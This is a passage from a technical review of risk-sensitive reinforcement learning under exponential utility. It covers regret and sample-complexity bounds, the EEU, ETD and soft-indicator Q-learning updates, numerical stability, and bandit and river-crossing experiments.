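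A year later Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, traced the H² in the exponent to the proof and to an excessively large bonus. The earlier proof followed the error in the values from the end of the episode back to the start, and each step could multiply that error by exp(|λ|H). Over H steps this gives exp(|λ|H²). The new proof follows the error in the exponentiated values, which satisfy

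exp(λQ(s, a)) = E[ exp(λ(r + V(s′))) ]

Here one step multiplies the error by only exp(λr) when λ is positive. Since r is at most 1, an episode of H steps multiplies it by at most exp(λH). The equation was already known, but nobody had used it to bound regret.

The bonus had to change as well. Late in an episode little reward remains to be collected, so the exponentiated values have a smaller range and need a smaller bonus. In the new algorithms the bonus multiplier for λ = 1 and H = 10 falls from about 22,000 at the first step to 1.7 at the last, where the old one stayed at 22,000 throughout. With both changes, the exponential factor in the regret bound becomes

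(exp(|λ|H) − 1) / (|λ|H)

Again with H = 10, this factor is 1.7 at |λ| = 0.1 and about 2,200 at |λ| = 1, where the old factor was about 10^128. Fei and colleagues point out that keeping |λ| below 1/H² would also have removed the H² term, but an agent with such a small λ would hardly be risk-sensitive.

### The part that no algorithm can avoid

Better proofs cannot remove the exponential altogether. The 2020 paper also has a lower bound: for sufficiently long episodes and many of them, any algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least the order of

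(exp(|λ|H/2) − 1) / |λ| × √(T log T)

The exponent in the regret contains H/2, but the number of samples grows with exp(|λ|H). When regret over K episodes grows as c√K, the average gap per episode is c/√K. Reducing that gap to ε therefore takes c²/ε² episodes, and squaring c doubles the exponent. For H = 10, exp(|λ|H) is about 2.7 at |λ| = 0.1, 148 at 0.5 and 22,000 at 1.

Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, state the lower bound directly as a number of episodes. Their agent explores, decides for itself when to stop, and must then output a policy whose certainty equivalent is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. For small ε, the hardest problems require a number of episodes of at least the order of

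SAH / (λ²ε²) × (exp(|λ|G) − 2 + exp(−|λ|G)) × log(1/δ)

where G is the largest total reward possible in one episode. Apart from constants, the dependence on λ is the same as in the last column of the table above.

The exponential factor alone overstates how many extra samples risk sensitivity requires, because the bound also has λ² in its denominator. With G = 10 and the same ε, the bound is only 9 per cent higher at |λ| = 0.1 than for a risk-neutral agent. It is about 6 times as high at |λ| = 0.5, 220 times at 1 and 1.2 million times at 2. A moderate λ can thus require almost no extra samples, while doubling a large one can make the hardest problems impractical to learn.

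The proof uses a problem in which the agent chooses when to leave a waiting state, which branch of a tree to follow and which action to take at the end. The agent then enters either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode, or a bad state, which gives no reward. One combination of time, branch and action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to the good state. For a risk-averse agent, the proof sets the probability of reaching the bad state to about exp(−|λ|H), so the agent needs many episodes to detect a difference that is important under its criterion. For a risk-seeking agent, the good state is equally rare.

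Essakine and Vernade give a second explanation of the difficulty, based on the imaginary adversary who alters the probabilities. The number of samples needed depends on how far the altered distribution lies from the true one. In the opening gamble, the agent at λ = −1 values the action as if the loss had a probability of 96 per cent, but the loss occurs in only 0.1 per cent of the data it learns from.

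The same paper's algorithm, Entropic-BPI, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic terms and constants. Converting the best earlier regret bounds into a number of episodes would have given a factor of exp(2|λ|H), which is 22,000 times larger for H = 10 and |λ| = 1. Part of the improvement comes from the stopping rule, which compares the remaining uncertainty with the size of the exponentiated value, because the certainty equivalent depends on that value's relative error. A version that never stops has a regret bound with the factor exp(|λ|H/2), as in the lower bound on regret. On a toy problem with eight states, it had lower regret than earlier algorithms at every λ tested, by a wider margin at larger |λ|.

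These results describe how the required number of samples grows, but are unsuitable for choosing how long to train. The upper bound contains a constant above 10^25, and its proof requires ε to be at most 2/(|λ|HS).

Using G in place of H matters more in practice. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, G is 1 however long the episode, and the exponential factor at |λ| = 1 is e, about 2.7, even with H = 100. If each step instead gives a reward of −1, returns in an episode of up to 100 steps range over almost 100 units, and shifting the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 leaves that range unchanged. At λ = −0.5 the factor is then about e^50, or 5 × 10^21. Two ways of rewarding an agent for reaching the same goal can therefore require enormously different numbers of samples in the worst case.

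### Discounted problems

When an agent discounts future rewards, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, and with rewards between 0 and 1 it is also the largest possible return. Mortensen and Talebi study the recursive criterion and give the agent a generative model, a simulator that samples the next state for any state and action the agent chooses. The agent therefore does not need to explore, so any remaining difficulty comes from the criterion.

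Their algorithm draws the same number of samples for every state and action, estimates the transition probabilities from them and runs value iteration on the estimated model. They prove that it needs at most about exp(2|λ|/(1 − γ)) samples and that every algorithm needs at least about exp(|λ|/(1 − γ)) in the worst case. Both bounds also include factors for the size of the problem and the accuracy required. The worst-case number of samples is exponential even with a perfect simulator. For the EEU version of Q-learning, λγ replaces λ in these formulas, so λ = −1 and γ = 0.9 give a lower-bound factor of e^9, about 8,100.

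The lower bound gives no information when |λ| is below (1 − γ) log 3, which is 0.11 for γ = 0.9, so it does not show how many samples a slightly risk-averse agent needs. All these figures assume rewards between 0 and 1; for any other range, λ has to be multiplied by the width of the range.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) later reduced the exponential factor in the upper bound to exp(|λ|/(1 − γ)). For γ = 0.95 and λ = −1, that factor fell from 2.4 × 10^17 to 4.9 × 10^8. The improvement came from a more careful analysis of the same algorithm, so the earlier figure reflected a loose proof. For learning the values, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 400 in this example. For learning a policy, the gap grows by a further factor of at most the number of states.

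In a small experiment, Mortensen and Talebi tested the algorithm on RiverSwim, a less contrived problem than those in the proofs. Its eight states lie in a row. Moving left is reliable and earns 0.05 at the left end, whereas moving right is uncertain but earns 1 at the right end. With γ = 0.95, they ran the algorithm 1,000 times on data sets of 160 to 1,600 samples, for λ = 0, −1 and −1.25. As predicted, more risk-averse agents needed more data for the same accuracy. The small change from −1 to −1.25 already made a large difference. The data sets were tiny compared with the worst-case factor of 4.9 × 10^8 at λ = −1, which suggests that RiverSwim is much easier than the problems in the proofs. Three values of λ on one problem are too few to check whether the growth is exponential.

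In many applications the agent must learn from records of past decisions because it has no simulator and cannot explore. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, prove upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed in this offline setting, again with exp(|λ|/(1 − γ)) as the leading exponential factor. Their algorithm lowers the rewards of state-action pairs with little data, so that the agent does not choose an action merely because its risks are missing from the records.

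The offline bounds also contain a coverage coefficient, which measures how well the data represent the states and actions that the best policy uses. To compute it, one takes the share of time that the best policy spends on each state-action pair, caps it at 1/S, where S is the number of states, and divides it by the pair's share of the data. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy spends 10 per cent of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, in a problem with eight states, the coefficient is at least 100, and the number of samples in the bound rises in proportion. If that pair never occurs in the data, the coefficient is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

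### What the convergence theorems assume

The algorithms above rely on bonuses, stored data or a simulator. Convergence theorems address whether a simple update reaches the right values if it runs forever. According to Fei and colleagues, Mihatsch and Neuneier proved convergence for updates that transform the temporal-difference error, and Shen and colleagues proved it for a general family of utility functions, but their proof needs a Lipschitz condition (a limit on steepness) that the exponential satisfies only on a bounded range.

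*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe et al., 2026) gives two convergent model-free algorithms for discounted problems with exponential utility. Model-free algorithms learn from samples without first estimating transition probabilities. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* adds rates that bound the error after a finite number of updates. These guarantees apply to a particular implementation only if it meets their assumptions.

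Convergence proofs for Q-learning normally require the learning rates to have an infinite sum, so that the agent can correct any initial error, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise dies out. RSQ uses a rate of (H + 1)/(H + t) at the t-th visit, which satisfies both conditions. With H = 10, the rate falls from 1 at the first visit to about 0.01 at the thousandth.

A fixed learning rate violates the second condition, so the estimate never settles. In the opening gamble, if an agent with λ = −1 keeps a moving average of the exponentials with α = 0.1 and starts from an estimate of 0, the first loss raises the average from 1 to about 2,200 and lowers the estimate to −7.7. The estimate passes −3.14 after about 44 further tries and is back within 0.1 of zero after about 95. The next loss is on average 1,000 tries away, so the agent values the gamble at almost nothing most of the time and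 occasionally greatly exaggerates the danger. More training does not help, and the agent's final policy depends on how recently the last loss occurred.

The proofs also require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Taking a random action with a fixed probability achieves this if the agent can keep returning to every state. The requirement fails if the exploration rate falls to zero too quickly, and no finite run can meet it. In the example with the sure −4, the agent recovers from its early bad luck only because it keeps exploring. A finite-time rate helps only if its constants are small enough to give a useful bound for a run as short as Pereira Neto's 300 episodes.

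The guarantee of Thoppe and co-authors is also limited to optimality among stationary policies, so an algorithm can converge as guaranteed and still do worse than a policy that changes over time. In the repeated bandit, the best policy for the whole return switches to the risky arm at the fourteenth pull. The best stationary policy always takes the sure arm, and its certainty equivalent is about 0.35 lower.

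Deep Q-networks depart further from these assumptions. The proofs for tables assume that each state-action pair has its own entry, but updating a network for one state also changes its values for others. The learning rate usually does not shrink as the theorems require. Learning from a replay memory resembles the offline setting, but the memory holds recent, correlated transitions from a changing policy, not the independent samples from a fixed distribution that the offline bounds assume. Training batches also seldom include rare outcomes. If one stored transition in a thousand contains the loss, a random batch of 32 includes such a transition about 3 per cent of the time.

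Some guarantees extend beyond tabular settings. Fei and colleagues cite a companion paper that covers linear and more general function approximation, and Bahrami and colleagues describe robust fitted-Z iteration, an offline method for risk-averse agents. That method requires data that cover the states reached by arbitrary policies, even under altered transition probabilities. A replay memory is unlikely to provide such data if it is filled by one agent that increasingly avoids actions it estimates to be dangerous.

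## Algebra: how single updates go wrong

An agent's update rule determines how far each sample moves its estimate of Q(s, a). The three rules that Pereira Neto compares all start from the same temporal-difference error, δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), but each uses a different formula to turn that error into a step. The numerical examples in this section are original calculations that apply the published formulas to simple cases, not results from the papers or from training runs.

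### Three formulas for one error

The EEU update averages the utility of the old estimate with the utility of the target:

U(Q) ← (1 − α) U(Q) + α U(r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

Converting the result back into reward and subtracting the old estimate gives the size of the move:

EEU step = (1/λ) log[ 1 − α + α exp(λδ) ]

The exponential temporal-difference (ETD) update applies the utility function to the error itself and subtracts a constant x0, called the acceptance level:

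ETD step = α [ U(δ) − x0 ] = α sign(λ) [ exp(λδ) − 1 ]

Here x0 is sign(λ), the utility of an error of zero. Without it, the estimate would keep drifting even when every prediction was right. The rule belongs to a family that Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014) developed in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* to model how people invest in a simulated stock market. Other increasing utility functions can replace the exponential.

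The soft-indicator (SITD) update comes from Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. It multiplies the ordinary step by a weight between 0 and 2:

SITD step = α × 2/(1 + exp(−λδ)) × δ

For negative λ, the weight is close to 2 when the outcome is much worse than expected and close to 0 when it is much better. The following table gives the steps for α = 0.1 and λ = −1.

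| Error δ | Ordinary Q-learning | EEU | ETD | SITD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | −1 | −7.70 | −2,202 | −2.00 |
| −1 | −0.1 | −0.159 | −0.172 | −0.146 |
| +1 | +0.1 | +0.065 | +0.063 | +0.054 |
| +10 | +1 | +0.105 | +0.100 | +0.00009 |

For errors of one unit the three risk-sensitive rules nearly agree, but for errors of ten units they have little in common.

The rules also differ when λδ is small. The EEU and SITD steps then approach αδ, as in ordinary Q-learning, whereas the ETD step approaches α|λ|δ. An ETD agent with α = 0.1 therefore has an effective learning rate of 0.01 at λ = −0.1 and 0.5 at λ = −5. A run in Pereira Neto's bandit has 150 updates, which at the lower rate move the estimate only about 78 per cent of the way to a sure reward. Varying λ while holding α constant thus also changes how fast the ETD agent learns. Dividing α by |λ| would remove this side effect for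 small errors.

### One fixed point

EEU and ETD have the same fixed point, meaning the estimate at which the average correction is zero. For EEU, the averaged utility stops moving when

exp(λQ) = E[ exp(λ × target) ]

For ETD, the average step is zero when

E[ exp(λ × (target − Q)) ] = 1

The current estimate Q is constant in this average, so exp(−λQ) factors out. Multiplying both sides by exp(λQ) gives the EEU equation. Both rules also take the same maximum over actions in the next state, so the equations match for every entry in the table.

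Pereira Neto states this result as a theorem, but his proof assumes that value iteration with the ETD rule has converged. It therefore identifies the values at which the rules can settle but does not show that a learner will reach them. For discounted problems with bounded rewards, a lemma by Shen and colleagues implies that the equations have exactly one solution, so the two learners cannot settle on different tables. Whether and how fast they settle depends on the individual updates.

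### Fast in one direction, slow in the other

If an EEU agent with α = 0.1 and λ = −5 has an estimate of 0, one reward of −1 lowers the estimate to −0.55, compared with −0.1 in ordinary Q-learning. A reward of 0 on the next try raises it by only 0.02. The agent needs about 30 rewards of 0 in a row to get back to −0.1.

The value −0.55 is the exact certainty equivalent of a gamble that gives a reward of −1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The EEU rule weights the latest sample as if its probability were α. If the bad reward occurs once in a thousand tries, a learning rate of 0.1 temporarily weights it as if it were a hundred times more common, and a strongly negative λ turns this into a large error in the estimate.

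In EEU, the new estimate always lies between the old one and the target, so it can never fall below the lower of its starting value and the worst target the agent has seen. It can still greatly underestimate an action's average, and recovery is slow because no upward step can exceed −log(1 − α)/|λ|, which is 0.021 in this example.

ETD has no such safeguard. With α = 0.1 and λ = −1, an error of −10 moves an estimate of 0 to about −2,202, although the target was −10. No upward step can exceed α, or 0.1, so the estimate needs about 22,000 updates to recover. During most of that climb, a second reward of −10 would also raise the estimate by almost 0.1, because it is far above the estimate. An agent that tries the action on 5 per cent of its visits to the state would need about 440,000 visits.

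Smaller errors can cause the same problem. At λ = −1 and α = 0.1, the ETD estimate overshoots its target whenever the outcome is more than about 3.6 below the estimate. At λ = −5, a shortfall of 0.25 is enough. On the risky bandit arm with payouts of −1, 0 and 1, a single −1 then moves an estimate of 0 to −14.7, and the arm needs about 140 further pulls to return to its correct value of −0.725. A run of 150 episodes is barely long enough for this recovery, especially as the agent now prefers the other arm.

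For positive λ the signs reverse, so estimates can rise quickly but fall slowly. At λ = 5, a reward of 1 raises an EEU estimate from 0 to 0.55, and the next reward of 0 lowers it by only 0.02. At λ = 1, an error of +10 raises an ETD estimate to about 2,202, and each later update can lower it by at most 0.1.

The two errors affect behaviour differently, however. A risk-averse agent seldom tries the action it has undervalued, whereas a risk-seeking agent keeps choosing the one it has overvalued. These repeated choices produce corrections, but the agent may act on the wrong value for thousands of tries. The overvaluation also spreads to the preceding state, because that state's target contains the largest estimate in the next state. An error of about 2,000 then enters an exponential, and double-precision arithmetic cannot store numbers above roughly exp(709). For negative λ, taking the maximum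 keeps the undervaluation from spreading as long as at least one other action still has a sensible estimate.

With a fixed learning rate, both estimates keep fluctuating, and their averages err in opposite directions. Over a long run on a single gamble, EEU makes the average of exp(λQ) equal to exp(λ × certainty equivalent), while ETD makes the average of exp(−λQ) equal to exp(−λ × certainty equivalent). Because the exponential is convex, the average EEU estimate lies on the risk-neutral side of the certainty equivalent and the average ETD estimate lies on the other side.

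The gap is wide for the gamble with a one-in-a-thousand loss of 10, whose certainty equivalent at λ = −1 is −3.14. With α = 0.1, the EEU estimate stays close to zero most of the time, whereas an ETD estimate is below −10, the worst possible payout, roughly 95 per cent of the time. Although the two agents have the same λ, learning rate and fixed point, most of the time the EEU agent would choose the gamble over a sure −1, while the ETD agent would choose a sure −10 over the gamble.

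### The soft indicator ignores large errors of one sign

SITD cannot jump by thousands, because its step is never more than twice the ordinary one. But it can be very slow to correct the errors it discounts. At λ = −1 and α = 0.1, the upward step is largest, at 0.056, when the outcome is about 1.28 above the estimate. Beyond that point, better outcomes produce smaller steps. If an estimate starts at −10 and the outcome is always 0, SITD needs about 12,500 updates to reach −1, compared with 22 for ordinary Q-learning.

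A risk-seeking agent likewise learns practically nothing from a severe penalty. At λ = 1, a first reward of −100 changes an estimate of 0 by less than 10^−41. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to an unfortunate starting value. To fix it, they keep the sigmoid between a minimum rate η and 1 − η, which they found most useful during the first few iterations. Using η permanently would pull the fixed point towards the average reward.

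The fixed point is correct only for some problems. Delétang and colleagues prove that it equals the certainty equivalent when the targets follow a Gaussian distribution. They checked this with 4,000 samples at each of five settings of λ between −4 and 4. Estimates from Gaussian samples settled around the true values. Estimates from uniformly distributed samples were biased whenever λ was not zero, although they still rose with λ.

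On the risky bandit arm, the bias grows with |λ|. SITD's fixed point lowers the arm's value by 0.126 at λ = −0.5, compared with an exact adjustment of 0.124. At λ = −2 the figures are 0.526 and 0.434, and at λ = −5 they are 0.972 and 0.725. An SITD agent is therefore more risk-averse on this arm than it should be for its λ, however long it trains.

With other distributions, the update can have more than one fixed point. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise. Its certainty equivalent at λ = −1 is 4.60. The average SITD step is zero at about 0.09, 5.7 and 9.78, and the middle value is unstable. An estimate that starts at 0 drifts towards 0.09, so the agent would choose a sure reward of 1 over this action. An estimate that starts at 10 stays near 9.78 until an unlucky run of zeros carries it below 5.7. The agent's apparent attitude to risk therefore depends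 on the starting estimate and on luck in the early rewards.

A biased fixed point can still produce a sensible ordering of policies. Delétang and colleagues trained deep agents at five values of λ from −0.8 to 0.8 in a small grid world with strong random wind, a reward at the goal and penalties for standing in water. As λ increased, the agents spent a steadily larger share of their time in the water. The agent at −0.8 took the longest route and did not always reach the goal.

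Pereira Neto's pseudocode for the transformed updates sets the acceptance level x0 to sign(λ), which is right for ETD but not for the soft indicator. The dissertation defines x0 as U(0), and the soft indicator is zero at an error of zero, so its acceptance level should also be zero. This agrees with the original rule, which subtracts nothing.

With x0 = sign(λ), an SITD agent would value a sure reward r at r + 0.74 for λ = −1 and at r − 0.74 for λ = 1. As λ approaches 0 from either side, the size of this shift approaches 1. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, the agent would value each step at about −0.05 for λ = −0.1 and −1.95 for λ = 0.1, although both agents should be nearly risk-neutral. The pseudocode may only be shorthand, and readers can check the source code that Pereira Neto published to see which x0 his experiments used.

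### Why bounded slopes matter

Shen and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a transformed error converges with probability one under two conditions. The learning rates must shrink in the usual way. The utility function u must also have a slope between two positive constants:

0 < ε ≤ (u(x) − u(y))/(x − y) ≤ L for all x ≠ y

The upper limit L prevents a small change in the error from causing an arbitrarily large change in the step. The lower limit ε ensures that a larger error always produces a noticeably larger correction. The exponential violates both limits when λ is negative. Its slope grows without limit as errors become more negative, which explains the jump to −2,202, and shrinks to zero for large positive errors, which explains the slow climb back. The soft indicator violates the lower limit because its steps start to shrink once a favourable error is large enough.

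An older rule, from *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Neuneier and Mihatsch, 1998), easily satisfies the condition. It multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. A positive κ makes the agent risk-averse, as a negative λ does. At κ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, an error of −10 lowers the estimate by 1.9 and an error of +10 raises it by 0.1. This 19-to-1 ratio holds for errors of any size, whereas the ETD ratio at λ = −1 is about 22,000 to 1 for errors of ±10.

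This piecewise-linear rule also avoids the dependence on reward scale. Multiplying all rewards by 100 multiplies the estimates by 100 and leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so κ = 0.5 has the same effect whether rewards are in cents or dollars. But convergence slows as κ approaches 1 or −1. Neuneier and Mihatsch show that each sweep of their value iteration multiplies the remaining error by at most 1 − α(1 − |κ|)(1 − γ). With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.99 at κ = 0 and 0.999 at κ = 0.9, so the guaranteed reduction in error per sweep is ten times smaller.

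They tested the rule on an artificial stock price that tended to rise but became more likely to crash at higher levels. As κ increased, the agent bought in fewer situations, and at κ = 0.9 it bought in only five. In 10,000 simulated runs from a risky starting point, agents with κ of 0.2 and 0.4 had fewer losses than the risk-neutral agent, and the three agents' gains did not differ significantly.

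The rule is stable, but it uses a different criterion from the exponential one. In the gamble with a one-in-a-thousand loss of 10, its fixed point at κ = 0.9 is about −0.19, whereas the exponential criterion gives −3.14 at λ = −1. On the risky bandit arm, a κ of about 0.6 matches λ = −2, so no single conversion from κ to λ works for both.

Neuneier and Mihatsch chose another criterion because they objected that exponential utility requires policies that change over time, even in discounted problems, and allows no corresponding model-free algorithm. The first objection is correct for the whole discounted return, but the recursive criterion that EEU solves has a stationary policy. The second objection was too strong, and their longer paper repeated it in a milder form in 2002. That same year, Borkar's *Q-learning for Risk-Sensitive Control* presented a counterpart of Q-learning for finite Markov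 chains and proved that it converges with probability one.

Delétang and colleagues revived the second objection in 2021, arguing that single samples cannot give an unbiased estimate of a certainty equivalent because its formula contains a logarithm. That is true, but an agent does not need such an estimate. It can average exp(λ × target), which single samples estimate without bias, and then take the logarithm, as EEU does. ETD avoids the logarithm altogether. The practical obstacle is that the exponentials vary enormously.

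### Truncation

Shen and colleagues truncate the exponential so that their theorem covers it. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, every correct Q-value lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ). For the exponential with x0 = sign(λ), errors at the solution therefore lie between −2R/(1 − γ) and 2R/(1 − γ). The truncated function equals the exponential on this interval and continues outside it as a straight line with a small positive slope. The solution stays the same because the truncation affects only errors that cannot occur there.

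The interval is too wide to prevent most of the damage. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, it runs from −20 to 20. At λ = −1 and α = 0.1, an error of −20 still moves the ETD estimate by about 48 million. Convergence is guaranteed in the limit, but the steepest slope on the interval is exp(40), or about 2 × 10^17, times the shallowest. The rate in the proof depends on that ratio, so it is uninformative about runs of any realistic length.

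Truncation does not always prevent overflow either. With R = 100 and γ = 0.99, the interval extends to 20,000 in each direction, so the largest exponential fits into double precision only if |λ| is below about 0.035. Without discounting, the interval is infinite, so truncation has no effect. A designer could limit the steps by choosing a narrower interval, but the proof that the solution is unchanged would no longer apply. Pereira Neto tests the published version.

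### Log-sum-exp changes the arithmetic only

EEU has an exact remedy for overflow. After the signs cancel, its update is

Q ← (1/λ) log[ (1 − α) exp(λQ) + α exp(λ × target) ]

Moving the factors 1 − α and α into the exponents turns the bracket into exp(A) + exp(B), with

A = λQ + log(1 − α)

B = λ × target + log α

If M is the larger of A and B, the update becomes

Q ← (1/λ) [ M + log(1 + exp(−|A − B|)) ]

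The computer now evaluates exponentials only of zero or negative numbers, so none of them can exceed 1. If the remaining exponential is too small to store, it becomes zero, which hardly affects the sum. Earlier work used this technique, called log-sum-exp, in value iteration, and Pereira Neto extends it to Q-learning and deep Q-networks with the EEU update.

Suppose λ = −1, α = 0.1, the estimate is 0 and the target is −1,000. The direct formula requires computing exp(1000), which overflows. In the new form, A is −0.105 and B is 997.7, so the new estimate is −997.7. The program no longer crashes, but the original formula would give the same result with unlimited precision. Each later reward of 0 raises the estimate by only about 0.105, so recovery takes about 9,500 updates.

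Log-sum-exp therefore cannot make the agent less sensitive to one bad sample, add rare outcomes missing from the data, or give a finite value to a problem that has none at the chosen λ. In the last case it may make the failure harder to notice, because the estimates can keep falling without an error message. It also does not help ETD. EEU takes a logarithm of the exponentials, so the large terms can cancel before the computer evaluates them, but the ETD step is the exponential itself.

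### What a deep network averages

A deep Q-network also needs numbers that are easy to learn. If returns range from −20 to 0 and λ = −1, their exponentials range from 1 to about 485 million. A squared-error loss would then depend almost entirely on the worst returns. A 1 per cent error on the largest exponential would be about a million times the difference between the exponentials for returns of −1 and −2, which are 2.7 and 7.4. Pereira Neto therefore has the network predict certainty equivalents, which stay on the scale of the rewards, and describes this change as crucial to learning.

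For each stored transition, his algorithm computes the EEU update, converts the result back into reward and uses it as the training target. The network then moves towards that target at the optimiser's own learning rate of 0.001. The conversion has a less obvious effect, because a network trained on squared error learns the average of its targets. It therefore averages after taking the logarithm, while the table averages exponentials first. If the optimiser's steps are small, the network settles where

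E[ log(1 − α + α exp(λδ)) ] = 0

At α = 1, this reduces to E[δ] = 0, the condition for an ordinary risk-neutral network, whatever the value of λ. As α approaches zero, it approaches the correct condition for the exponential criterion. α = 0.1 lies in between, so in the network α affects risk sensitivity as well as the speed of learning.

The effect is small on the risky bandit arm at λ = −5, where the network would settle at −0.694 instead of −0.725. In the gamble with a one-in-a-thousand loss of 10, at λ = −1, it would settle at about −0.08 instead of −3.14, even with unlimited data in the right proportions. Reducing α to 0.01 gives −0.64. These figures assume that the algorithm starts from the estimate for the current state and action, as the tabular version does. The pseudocode has the next state there instead, apparently by mistake.

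An ETD network's target is the current estimate plus the ETD step, which averages zero at the correct certainty equivalent. The rare loss therefore keeps its full influence, but it produces a target of −2,202, which a network cannot fit without disturbing its predictions for other states. The logarithm in EEU keeps its targets small, but it also removes most of the rare loss from the average.

For the soft indicator, Delétang and colleagues recommend multiplying the ordinary training loss by the sigmoid weight and treating that weight as a constant when computing the gradient. The resulting update has the same fixed point as the tabular rule, including its bias when targets are not Gaussian.

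## Experiments: learned policies compared with exact solutions

Calculations on single updates can show that a rule is fragile, but not how often training ends with the wrong policy. To measure this, Pereira Neto trained agents with each of the three updates and compared their policies with those found by value iteration at the same λ. He used two tasks, the two-armed bandit and a river crossing, and also tested the deep Q-network on the river crossing. The learning rate α was 0.1 in all the comparisons below. In October 2023 he was preparing a paper on these results, but no published version or independent replication appears to have followed.

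### The bandit

The average rewards r0 and r1 of the two arms range from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.025, and λ takes the values ±0.1, ±0.5, ±2 and ±5. For each combination, Pereira Neto trained 100 agents for 150 episodes and coloured a point on a map by how many of them learned to prefer Arm 1, the risky arm. (He gives the number of combinations as 30 × 30 × 8, but this spacing implies 41 × 41 × 8, or 13,448.) Value iteration produces a sharp border between the two choices, but in the learned maps the border becomes a band where some agents choose one arm and some the other.

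With EEU, the learned maps almost matched the exact ones at every λ. The band stayed parallel to the line of equal average rewards, which suggests that the agents near the border erred by chance rather than from a systematic bias.

Value iteration gave the same maps with ETD as with EEU, as expected from their shared fixed point. The learned ETD maps differed from the value iteration maps in several places. At λ = −5, the ETD agents did not learn to choose the risky arm in the small corner of the map where it is still the better choice.

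The size of ETD's downward steps can explain this. At the most favourable point in the corner, the sure arm pays −0.5 and the risky arm pays −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, so the risky arm never pays less. If the estimate for the risky arm starts at 0 and the first three pulls pay 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.26. A payout of −0.5 then lowers it to about −4.1, and the agent switches to the sure arm. The risky arm's estimate would overtake the sure arm's again only after about 36 more pulls of the risky arm, which is more than most agents will make in 150 episodes.

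At λ = ±0.1, the ETD band was no longer parallel to the line of equal averages, probably because ETD's effective learning rate is only 0.01 at these settings. After twenty pulls, an arm that always pays 0.5 is estimated at only about 0.09. If both arms pay well, an agent can therefore stay with whichever it tried first, because its estimate for the other is still 0. If both arms pay badly, each pull makes the other arm look better, so the agent keeps switching and compares them properly. How well the agent chooses then depends on where the pair of arms lies on the map, which would tilt the band. At λ = 5, where ETD's large jumps go upwards, the agents disagreed over a wider area with ETD than with EEU.

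SITD produced borders that were not parallel at λ = 2 and λ = 5, and here the value iteration borders had the same slant as the learned ones. Pereira Neto attributes this to the different transformation, but that cannot fully explain it. Adding a constant to an arm's rewards raises its SITD fixed point by the same constant, so the exact border should still be parallel. At λ = 5 the border should also barely appear on the map, because the risky arm's fixed point is 0.972 above its average reward and exceeds the sure arm's nearly everywhere.

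The slant may come from the final line of his value-iteration pseudocode, which ranks actions by applying the utility function to the rewards, whereas the update applies it to the errors. Both give the same ranking for the exponential, but not for the soft indicator. At λ = 5, ranking by rewards would place the border 0.64 from the line of equal averages when r1 is −0.5 and 0.30 from it when r1 is 0, a visible slant. Q-learning ranks actions by their estimated values, so its similar slant needs another explanation, perhaps too few pulls of the less attractive arm. The SITD maps are therefore weak evidence about the soft indicator itself.

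### The river crossing

The larger task is a 10 × 10 grid with a river between two banks. The agent starts in the lower left corner and has to reach the lower right corner, and every action gives a reward of −1. It can walk north along the bank to a bridge in the top row or enter the water earlier. The agent always moves as intended on the banks and the bridge. In the river, it moves as intended 75 per cent of the time, and otherwise the current pushes it one cell south. A waterfall at the southern edge returns the agent to the start.

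Pereira Neto summarises each policy by its number of safe steps, which are the steps the agent takes north along the left bank before turning east. The number ranges from one, the most risk-seeking choice, to nine, the most risk-averse, which takes the agent to the bridge. He varies λ from −1.5 to 1.5 in increments of 0.1.

The task comes from *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017), which used it to study how a planner should weigh the probability of reaching a goal against the cost. The grid was 5 cells wide and 100 high, the current pushed the swimmer south with a probability of 0.4 to 0.8, and the waterfall was a dead end. In Pereira Neto's version, a fall delays the swimmer, who can still reach the goal.

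A simple calculation, which is not part of the dissertation, shows how the nine attitudes trade a shorter crossing against the risk of falling. Suppose that the agent takes k safe steps and then always heads east, with no discounting. A successful crossing takes exactly 2k + 9 steps, because each push to the south saves a step on the far bank. The agent falls if the current pushes it south k times before it has made eight successful moves east. The following table gives the results.

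| Safe steps | Chance of a fall per attempt | Average steps to the goal | Certainty-equivalent cost at λ = −0.1 | Certainty-equivalent cost at λ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 56.9 | infinite | 13.8 |
| 2 | 70% | 32.6 | infinite | 14.5 |
| 3 | 47% | 25.2 | infinite | 15.8 |
| 4 | 29% | 22.5 | infinite | 17.4 |
| 5 | 16% | 22.0 | 33.7 | 19.2 |
| 6 | 8% | 22.6 | 27.4 | 21.1 |
| 7 | 4% | 23.8 | 26.2 | 23.1 |
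| 8 | 2% | 25.4 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| 9 (bridge) | 0% | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |

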